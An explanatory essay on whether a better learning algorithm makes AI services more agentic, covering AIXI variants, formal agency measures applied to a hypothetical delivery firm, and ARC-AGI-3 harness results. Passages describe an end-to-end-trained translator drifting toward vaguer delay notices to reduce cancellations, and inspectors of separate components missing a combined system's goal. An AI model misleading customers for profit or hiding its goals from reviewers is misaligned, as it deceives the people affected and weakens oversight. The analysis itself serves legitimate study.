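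A system needs an objective before it can have a Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without one, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Forecasters are an awkward case for this claim, because anyone can check a forecast and many people pay for forecasts. The formal framework can include forecasters by treating each guess as an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins money if the guess is correct. The framework calls the player an agent even though the guess has no effect on the coins, so a high score does not show that a system is an agent in Drexler's sense.

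The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting those environments by simplicity.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, classify AIXI as a learning algorithm, so its counterpart in current practice is the design of a language model together with its training procedure. They warn that AIXI would need the same training data before it could be compared with a finished model. A specialised method might still beat AIXI on some set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually win as the set of tasks broadens. They use the score only as a guide and count a system as superintelligent if it outperforms large groups of experts, a threshold far below AIXI.

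### Moving the work into the predictor

The equations for AIXI separate learning from choosing actions, but an equally capable system need not. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant called Self-AIXI that does almost no planning. Like AIXI, it has a mixture *ξ* that predicts the environment. It also has a second mixture, *ζ* (zeta), that predicts its own future actions from its past ones. It values each action by working out what would follow if it took that action now and then behaved as *ζ* predicts, and it takes the action with the highest value.

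Each such choice is at least as good, by the system's own estimates, as the behaviour it expected of itself. The choice goes into the history, *ζ* learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next choice improves on that. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero work in a related way, by searching for good moves and training a network to predict what the search will find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats Self-AIXI as the extreme case, and suggests that people work similarly, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

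In tests with simplified, computable versions, Self-AIXI outperformed AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. Catt and colleagues also proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's over time. The proof assumes that the policies under consideration include Self-AIXI's own. It also assumes a technical condition on how errors behave when the system departs from its usual actions. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this condition would hold except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee call assumptions in the proof unjustified, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a case in which Self-AIXI does not converge to AIXI.

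The machine example suggests what can go wrong. Suppose a system of this kind has ten tries left and predicts that it will choose the safe option on the last nine whatever happens. Using the machine once would then yield 0.738 + 6.75 = 7.488 expected successes, slightly less than the 7.5 from playing safe throughout. It therefore plays safe, which confirms its prediction about itself. The first try is worthwhile only if the system assigns a probability of at least 7 per cent to staying with the machine after a success. Kim and Lee repair the proof by making the system occasionally take a random action. This guarantees close to the best possible performance, within a margin that depends on how often the system acts at random.

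They also describe a system, AIQI, that neither models the environment nor plans. It predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally a random one. They prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal performance, provided that its hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards under its own behaviour. A system can therefore pursue long-term reward without any component that an engineer would recognise as a planner, because the quantity it predicts already includes later rewards.

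Both designs reduce the choice rule to a single argmax, and in Self-AIXI even that can become almost redundant. Catt and colleagues prove that, if the policy class includes Self-AIXI's own policy, the behaviour that *ζ* predicts converges in expectation to the system's actual behaviour. An engineer could therefore eventually replace the argmax with actions drawn from *ζ* and see almost no change. The resulting system would consist entirely of predictors but would behave like an agent, because its self-predictor had learned from an agent's actions.

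This result narrows Maxwell's argument but doesn't refute it. A system that gets better at predicting weather or protein shapes still only predicts. But if a predictor learns from records of goal-directed behaviour and its outputs control what happens next, better predictions also make it better at imitating an agent. The learning algorithm is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data and how the outputs are used.

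Genewein and colleagues draw a connection to language models, which are also first trained to predict. On their account, the AIXI recipe would add explicit planning and decision-making to a powerful predictor. They consider it an open question how far current scaffolds do this and how far models trained by reinforcement learning have learned to make such decisions internally.

### Why general agents need world models

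A capable agent must have learned something about its world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A goal can consist of several subgoals in sequence, and its depth is the number of subgoals. An agent has failure rate *δ* up to depth *n* if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

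Their theorem says that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices under different goals can work out the environment's probabilities. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For a transition with probability 0.8 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need a depth of about 900 to reach the same 0.06 bound. An unreliable agent that can sometimes complete very long tasks must therefore still have learned a lot about its environment. Rare transitions are an exception, because the error can be large relative to a small probability.

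The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. With the machine from the earlier example, the agent could choose between getting more than 50 successes in 100 tries and getting 50 or fewer, then choose again with a different dividing line. If the agent switches sides at about 80, this shows that the machine's success rate is about 0.8. The procedure requires only the agent's choices, not access to its internal workings.

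Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next state. The choices of a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The agent may have a model, as the one-step chooser did, but does not need one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to partly observable environments and to less general agents.

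The theorem by Richens and colleagues is compatible with Kim and Lee's result because the two concern different things. AIQI has no separate component that models the environment, but the theorem is about information implicit in a policy, wherever that information is stored. The theorem also applies to agents that must handle many goals on request, while AIQI pursues a single stream of reward.

The theorem shows that broad, long-range competence at goals requires knowledge of the world. The converse does not hold, since the forecaster has a good world model and pursues no goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. But they observe that an accurate world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further contact with the environment. A powerful general learner would therefore remove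 one of the main obstacles to building an agent. This fits Shah's prediction that somebody would build one, which could be right even if learning never creates goals.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out one version of the idea, suggested by the phrase "one true learning algorithm", that a single procedure is best at everything. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible assignment of answers to questions is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on questions they have not yet seen. He and William Macready published a version for search and optimisation in 1997.

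For example, suppose a learner predicts the digits of a three-digit binary sequence, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After the learner sees 1, 1, the remaining possibilities are 110 and 111, so either guess about the third digit has a one-half chance of being right. The same is true after any other beginning, so a sophisticated learner is right half the time on average, as is one that guesses by flipping a coin.

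Solomonoff's guarantee is consistent with this. His predictor falls behind one that already knows the sequence by at most the sequence's complexity. When all long sequences are equally likely, nearly all of them are random, and a random sequence of *n* binary digits has a complexity of about *n* bits. A predictor that gives 0 and 1 even odds at every step also falls *n* bits behind, so for these sequences the guarantee doesn't ensure any improvement over chance.

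No learner can outperform others without some assumption about which problems are more common, because all learners perform equally well on average when every problem has equal weight. Solomonoff assumes that simpler problems are more common. Anyone who rejects this appeal to Occam's razor needs another weighting. A "true" algorithm can therefore at most be one whose assumptions suit the world it is in.

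The theorem is compatible with general intelligence, although it is sometimes taken to rule it out. Brains are learners too, so the theorem gives them the same average accuracy as coin-flippers over all possible worlds, yet they do very well in this world, which is highly structured. The theorem also allows an algorithm to learn faster than the brain on every task people care about, which is all Maxwell's definition requires. It has no bearing on agency, because it covers only how well procedures perform, not what anyone uses them for.

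### Limits of the ideal

Genewein and colleagues list several weaknesses of the AIXI framework. The most obvious is that AIXI cannot be computed. No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every hypothesis, and even with those values AIXI would have to search an impossibly large tree of futures. Computable approximations can in principle improve with more computation, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. The theory shows that the best possible learner can serve equally well inside a forecaster or a planner, but not that the most efficient way to build a good learner keeps forecasting and planning separate. In practice, it might be easier to train a system that combines them, as Self-AIXI partly does.

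AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world. Its hypotheses cover every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI itself or other AIXI agents. This limits how well the theory applies to the concern that agents will try to stay in existence, because a real agent runs on hardware that people can alter or switch off. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a version in which agents are part of the world they reason about and can take account of others like themselves.

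The remaining weakness is the choice of reference machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs whose lengths define complexity. Changing the machine changes those lengths by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other, so theorists often ignore the difference. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent systems if the machine was simple, but they admitted that it could change how agents rank and that nobody had found an elegant solution. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* notes that the choice of universal prior can substantially affect behaviour.

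The constant matters more for a system that acts than for one that only predicts. Suppose that, on some reference machine, the program for the good kind of machine is almost seven bits longer than the program for the bad kind. The good kind then starts with a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.5, and after two successes the learner predicts another with a probability of only 0.33. A forecaster that keeps receiving results from a good machine usually corrects this within about a dozen results. The ten-step planner takes the safe option every time, so it never gets the results it would need to correct its estimate.

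## Whether an algorithm swap changes agency under different criteria

AIXI's equations show which part learns and which part chooses actions, but real services have no such labels, and Self-AIXI showed that the choosing can happen inside a predictor. We therefore need a test that can tell whether a swap has made a service more of an agent without relying on those labels. Researchers have proposed several such tests, which give conflicting results even in simple cases.

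A delivery firm can serve as an example for all the criteria. It has a translator for messages between the firm, its drivers and its customers, a route planner that chooses roads, and a scheduler that assigns parcels to vans and time slots. The firm replaces the learning algorithm behind all three with something close to the one true learning algorithm.

Most of the calculations concern the planner's choice each morning between sending the vans by the ring road and sending them through the city centre. The planner chooses after reading a traffic feed, which shows one of ten patterns. Over 20 mornings, each pattern appears twice. The old planner picks the faster road in eight of the patterns, so it is right on 16 mornings. The new planner is right on all 20. The papers that propose the tests do not discuss this firm, so the verdicts and figures for it are inferences from their definitions.

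### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses the system's mechanics, and the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the two stances into competing statistical hypotheses. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a policy that usually takes the best action for that goal. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

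*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

*M*_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses assign to the observed outputs, averaged over possible goals. *M*_d is the corresponding probability for the devices.

A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if the room is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network only reacts to the current position, yet it can play Go well without searching ahead. Stating the goal of winning at Go is much easier than listing the network's numerical weights. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider the network a strong candidate for the intentional stance, so on their account a frozen model can be an agent.

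They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle could react only to the cell in front of it and to its last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as likely under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. The method still classified a 66-step path to the blue balloon as an agent's, although 36 steps would have been enough. It classified running in circles as a device's behaviour, and gave random movement a 0.92 probability of being a device's.

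The same formulas apply to the route planner. The device hypotheses learn a separate rule for each traffic pattern, and they give a probability of 1/3 to two identical choices in one pattern. Both planners repeat their choices in all ten patterns, so *M*_d is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1/59,049. For the goal of taking the faster road, with an unknown error rate, the agent hypothesis gives *k* correct choices out of *T* a probability of

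1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*)],

where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* mornings out of *T*. This is 1/101,745 for the old planner and 1/21 for the new one. The probability that the planner is an agent therefore rises from 0.37 to more than 0.999, although both planners are frozen and do the same job. The new one is simply better at it, which makes its goal a better explanation of what it does.

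### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to criticise tests that consider only what a system actually does, since the rock is very good at reducing the flow of water.

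In their own example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. An experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse repeated trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese tends to be. The mouse should also switch to going left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice usually carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose.

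Two more interventions show why the mouse's behavior changed. If the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, and the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location, it had been responding because of the consequences of its choice. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, and the mouse stops responding to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that runs such checks on every pair of variables and returns a diagram showing which are decisions and which are objectives. They prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

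An existing thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in cold weather even if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy in general is not.

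Suppose a fault in the vans' software swaps the planner's two commands, so that "ring road" sends the vans through the centre. The old and new planners both keep issuing the same commands as before, so the vans take the slower road whenever the planner selects the faster one. Neither frozen planner is an agent on this test, so replacing the old planner with the new one doesn't change whether the system is an agent.

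The one exception is when the planner's inputs include yesterday's journey times. A sufficiently general model might detect from them that something is wrong and reverse its commands, even with its parameters frozen. If it does, and the old model had the same inputs but did not use them, the swap would turn a system that fails the test into one that passes, with no change to the task or the inputs.

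### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues classify a system as either an agent or not, and the result depends on whether the person drawing the diagram includes separate variables for how things work. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that the mouse counts as an agent in one diagram but not in another, although both describe the same situation. It proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a continuous measure that does not need these extra variables.

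To calculate it, a researcher chooses the decisions to study and a utility function *U*. For each level of expected utility that is possible, the researcher finds the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent agents that pursue *U* with different degrees of competence. The researcher then takes whichever one best predicts the system's actual choices and compares it with random guessing:

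MEG = max E[Σ (log *π*\*(*D* | information) − log(1/*n*))].

The sum runs over the decisions *D*, and *n* is the number of options in each. The average E is over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the candidate policies *π*\*. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' examples, a mouse chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best candidate policy has an average log score of −0.50 and random guessing has −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

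The route planner's choice has the same structure. The planner scores 0.19 before the swap and 0.69 after it, so it has become more goal-directed without changing its goal. Scores add up over decisions, to a maximum of about 208 over 300 mornings, so a comparison of two services has to cover the same number of similar choices.

A high goal-directedness score requires a goal that is hard to achieve by accident. In a grid experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four and tested the best policy for each version. Goal-directedness towards the official reward fell as the task became easier, because more policies did well. If the firm's time slots were so wide that any schedule met them, a scheduler that never missed one would score zero for goal-directedness towards punctuality.

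MEG measures behaviour under the conditions in which it is observed. After the fault in the vans' software, the new frozen planner would send the vans down the slower road every morning and still score 0.69, because a policy that always defeats a goal is as predictable as one that always achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an optional negative sign for such cases. They also suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely predict its behaviour in familiar conditions.

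### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can determine whether a system is an agent until someone has made four choices. They start from a definition in the philosophical literature, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each condition requires a commitment that the system itself does not supply:

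- where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings;
- which causal variables to use when deciding where an action comes from;
- what makes a goal meaningful, given that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be described as aiming for 20 degrees;
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Together these make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

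They point out that a fixed policy is adaptive if adapting means changing output in response to a new input, but not if it means changing the underlying rule. The frozen route planner is therefore adaptive in one frame and not in the other, both before and after the swap. Someone who judged the old planner in one frame and the new planner in the other would find a change in agency that the swap did not cause.

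Swapping the algorithm can change whether the planner counts as an agent, depending on the commitment about what makes a goal meaningful. If a goal is meaningful when it predicts behaviour well enough, and the threshold is a MEG score of 0.5, the old planner has no meaningful goal and the new one does. Such judgements depend on the frame, but they are not arbitrary, because once the frame is fixed, whether the planner reverses its commands after the fault is a matter of fact.

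### The swap under four conditions

How much the swap matters depends on how the firm uses the new algorithm. It might train each model separately and then freeze it. It might let each service keep learning from the results of its own work. It might freeze the models but give them a log of past jobs that all three can read and add to. Or it might train all three together to maximise the firm's profit over the next year, and continue this training while they are in use.

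The table compares each arrangement with the old services, which the firm trained separately and froze. All the verdicts are inferences from the four accounts.

| Arrangement after the swap | Orseau and colleagues: is a goal the better explanation? | Kenton and colleagues: would the policy adapt? | MacDermott and colleagues: does a goal predict more? | Abel and colleagues: is it an agent in a fixed frame? |
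|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen models | More often, if the service does its task better | No, as before, unless the model can infer changes from its inputs | Yes, for the same task | Usually no change |
| Continued learning | More often, and still so after conditions change | Yes, each service for its own score | Yes, and it recovers after a change | Yes, if updates count as adaptation |
| Shared log | More often, though partly because of how the test treats inputs | Yes, if the log records outcomes and the models use them | Possibly, for goals that need coordination | Depends on whether the log is inside the boundary |
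| End-to-end training on profit | Yes, with profit as the goal | Yes, as one agent | Yes, even for the translator's effect on profit | Yes, if the boundary surrounds all three and training counts as adaptation |

Maxwell's claim is strongest when the models are frozen. The two behavioural measures rise, but only because the planner is better at the task it already had. Its planning horizon is still one morning, and neither measure is evidence that it has any other goal. Apart from the model that can infer changes from its inputs, nothing in the frozen arrangement makes a service respond to consequences it previously ignored.

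A system that would otherwise fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agency can pass it by continuing to learn. In their simple example, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its later choices depend on earlier rewards, so under the test the choice counts as a decision and the reward as its objective. A planner that learns from journey times also passes, because it will eventually reverse its commands after the software fault. Even the translator passes if it learns from corrected translations, since it would adapt to a new style of correction. Its objective is then to match the corrections, which is much narrower than what most people mean by an agent's goal.

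The old algorithm would also have passed if the firm had left it running, so the change in verdict doesn't depend on the new algorithm. Kenton and colleagues measure behaviour after learning has settled down, however long that takes. Learning efficiency affects the result only when behaviour is measured over a shorter period, such as the 20 mornings after the fault. If the new planner corrects itself after three mornings, it is right on 17 and has a MEG score of 0.27. If the old algorithm needs ten, it is right on ten of the 20 and scores zero. With the optional negative sign, a perfect planner that stayed frozen would score −0.69.

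A shared log lets frozen models change their behaviour from day to day. If the log records late arrivals and the scheduler has learned to use such records, it can allow more time for a difficult street. A better learning algorithm is more likely to produce a scheduler that does this, so the change in behaviour depends on both the algorithm and the arrangement. The system has adapted if its boundary includes the log; otherwise, a fixed function has received a different input. Abel and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty, which goes back to the physicist Niels Bohr, about whether a stick is part of the person holding it.

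The log also exposes a weakness in the comparison between agents and devices. Suppose its contents are different every morning, and the device hypotheses need a separate rule for each combination of log and traffic pattern. They can then give each choice a probability of at most 1/2, so *M*_d falls from 1/59,049 to (1/2)²⁰, or 1/1,048,576. The probability that the old planner is an agent rises from 0.37 to 0.91, although it has made the same choices. A broader set of devices, including some that ignore the log, would remove most of this effect.

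Training on the firm's yearly profit makes the most difference to the translator. Suppose an exact translation of a delay notice leads 10 customers in 100 to cancel, and a vaguer one leads 6. The exact wording scores higher on accuracy, but the vague one may score higher on profit. If customers gradually stop trusting vague notices, the exact wording could score higher on yearly profit too. In either case, the wording now depends on how customers react, and a change in the cancellation rules could change how a sentence is translated.

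Learning efficiency also matters more here than in the other arrangements. Suppose the firm sends 100 delay notices a day and loses £10 on each cancellation. The vague wording is then worth £40 a day, while daily total profit has a standard deviation of about £2,000. A learner that only compared total profit under the two wordings would need about 20,000 days of each, or more than a century in total, before the difference was twice its standard error. If it instead worked out that wording affects cancellations and that cancellations affect profit, it could count the cancellations and have an answer in about a week.

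Both learners pass Kenton and colleagues' test in principle, because the test allows unlimited repetition. Within any period that matters to the firm, only the efficient learner makes the translator adjust its wording to increase profit. Maxwell's claim is weakest in this arrangement, because replacing the algorithm can change the system's behavior even if the firm was already training everything on profit.

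Maxwell could reply that the firm, not the algorithm, chose the profit score and the one-year horizon. That is correct, and end-to-end training on a new score is not strictly an algorithm swap, because a swap leaves each service's task unchanged. But by replying this way, Maxwell would concede that a better algorithm can make an existing long-term objective effective when it would have had almost no influence under a worse algorithm.

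A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues suggests how an auditor could look for this before the year is over. If today's decisions can affect the year's profit only through the state of the firm tonight, including its cash, vans and customers' opinions, they must be at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the profit. But the auditor would have to measure everything that carries the effect, and finding goal-directedness towards tonight's state would not prove that the system was pursuing anything beyond it.

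### Where to draw the boundary

Each service can fail a test that the whole system passes. Suppose customers' messages name the front or back entrance equally often, and the translator always gets this right. Its MEG score is 0.69 with respect to whether the driver finds the right door. The firm then adds the correct entrance to the route planner's instructions, and drivers try every door that either service names. The translator's score falls to zero, even though the translator hasn't changed, because the parcel now arrives whatever the translator does. The planner scores zero for the same reason. But the pair scores at least 0.69 if we treat the two outputs as one set of decisions, since drivers would miss some deliveries if both services named doors at random.

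Kenton and colleagues discuss a more serious case from reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. Their algorithm identifies two agents. The actor's objective is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic's is to predict accurately. Neither aims to obtain reward, but the combination clearly does. A less detailed diagram that leaves out the advice shows a single agent that pursues reward and has an incentive to influence the world to get it.

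An inspector who examined only the parts could therefore miss the goal of the whole system. Kenton and colleagues show how this might happen with a plausible but mistaken diagram that doesn't treat the actor as an agent. Anyone analysing that diagram would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. The same could happen in the delivery firm if one service forecast profits and another chose the option with the highest forecast.

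The algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and merge separate agents. When several decisions serve the same objective, it assigns them to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error in one of their examples, where a robot and a human share a goal and the algorithm identifies them as a single agent. In the delivery firm, the algorithm would treat the three services as one agent if they were trained end to end on profit. It would also include the drivers in that agent if they worked only to increase profit.

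The choice of variables matters even when there is only one artefact. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermometer, its blueprint, and the accuracy of its readings. When the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is its objective. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out accuracy instead makes the thermometer the objective. These descriptions are all reasonable, but they place the agency in different parts of the same process.

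*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) mentions research on group agency, which studies how collectives from ant colonies to corporate boards can act as coherent agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the one by Kenton and colleagues, and describes an agentic system by how people, agents and their environment interact. On that approach, testing the firm's three models one at a time would miss much of what determines how they behave together.

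A system can also fail a test that its parts pass. Suppose the scheduler learns to maximise the number of parcels in each van, while the planner learns to minimise time on the road. The scheduler overloads the vans and the planner skips distant stops. Each adapts effectively to improve its own score, but parcels are left undelivered, and no simple goal explains the combined behaviour well.

### Services trained as one computation graph

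A commenter in Shah's thread asked why the choice had to be between separate services and a unified agent. In their example, one language service supports several others, including text classifiers, a spelling corrector for keyboards and a translator. The services would keep their separate jobs but learn as one system. The others would send information about their errors back to the language service, which would use it to improve the representation of language they all share.

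The commenter then conjectured that a collection of services is equivalent to some utility-maximising agent if it can be described as a stochastic computation graph and is trained end to end by approximate backpropagation. A stochastic computation graph is a diagram of connected calculations, some involving chance, through which a training procedure can estimate how each parameter affects the final score. Backpropagation works backwards from errors to adjust the parameters.

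The commenter doubted that the conjecture would apply to CAIS. A collection of services probably can't be usefully described as this kind of graph, unless the idea of a graph is extended to cover services that create new services and attach them to it. But the commenter thought there could be a spectrum, in which developers train some groups of services end to end and leave others separate. Shah broadly agreed and said he rarely meant to imply a strict dichotomy. His main concern was that the shared representation would become more specialised to the services that used it and harder for people to interpret.

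As worded, the conjecture is almost trivial, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A more useful version would be that the trained system maximises the score its developers chose. End-to-end training makes this more likely, since it adjusts every part of the system in the direction that seems to improve that score. It doesn't guarantee this outcome, because approximate training can stop at a mediocre solution, and the system may behave differently in conditions it did not encounter during training.

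Drexler argued that a system of services is not equivalent to a utility-maximising agent. Shah's summary gives the game-theoretic reason that a group of rational agents often does not behave like one rational agent. A reader of Drexler's 2023 update objected that this is true of only some groups. In the delivery firm, if the scheduler and planner have separate scores, one can gain at the other's expense, and the firm as a whole may pursue nothing consistently. If both learn from the firm's profit, neither gains by lowering it. A shared score therefore removes the conflict of interest that Shah's reason depends on, although services that see different information may still fail to coordinate.

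Shah's distinction between integration and long-term goals still applies after end-to-end training. If the firm trained the same graph on how many minutes its vans spend on the road today, the score would not reward the services for sacrificing anything today to get a better result next month.

A researcher could use MEG to test the more useful version of the conjecture by measuring how well the shared score predicts the decisions of all three services together, and comparing this with how well their separate task scores predict them. MacDermott and colleagues caution that the calculation may be intractable for large systems. It also requires running various policies in the system's environment, and few firms would let a researcher test random schedules on their customers.

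## Experiments that change one part of a system

Benchmark developers can test one model in several scaffolds, or several models in one scaffold, on the same tasks. Few firms would allow such comparisons in their own operations. A direct test of Maxwell's claim would replace only the learning algorithm and measure agency. Most published experiments replace something else and measure how well the system performs.

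### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and plan a way to reach it. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a system's score on each level is the ratio of human actions to its own actions, squared and capped at 1. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore gets 1 per cent. The score doesn't count computation between actions, so it partly measures how efficiently a system learns from experience, but not how efficiently it uses computation.

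ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives models from every developer the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long.

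The widely quoted scores are 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter. These come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fairer comparison is along each row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
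| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effort setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter, which was also cheaper than the Standard harness at every setting. At maximum effort, the adapter cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

An earlier experiment suggests why the harness matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth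 as much output. OpenAI was testing its own model. It also reported the two changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

In both experiments the model's parameters stayed the same, but the new harness let the system keep more of what it had worked out during a game. This is almost the reverse of Maxwell's swap. The software around the model made the system better at learning from experience, without a new training algorithm. The system's objective did not change either, since each game has the same winning condition in both harnesses. The scores measure only performance, so they cannot show whether Astra would pursue anything beyond the game.

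A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of a particular task. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar environment and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguished such harnesses from general settings available to every customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepted the general settings as long as testers disclosed them and the cost.

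### Different models in the same scaffold

Results from the Standard harness show the effect of changing only the model. The best score at the March launch was 0.37 per cent, which the April revision of the benchmark's paper raised to 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent although the two scores came from different harnesses.

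Replacing a model is a much larger change than replacing its learning algorithm, because the new model may also be bigger or have learned from different data. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games, Witness, on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore come from training on similar puzzles.

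Results from other benchmarks differ on whether the model or the scaffold, also called a harness, matters more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites Agents' Last Exam, in which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points. The second range is larger partly because larger groups usually have wider ranges. If the scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation is about 2.1 points across harnesses and 5.2 across models, a ratio of about 2.4, compared with 3.4 for the ranges.

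*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7 per cent, and differences between scaffolds 0.3 per cent. But the scaffold could still have a large effect on the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

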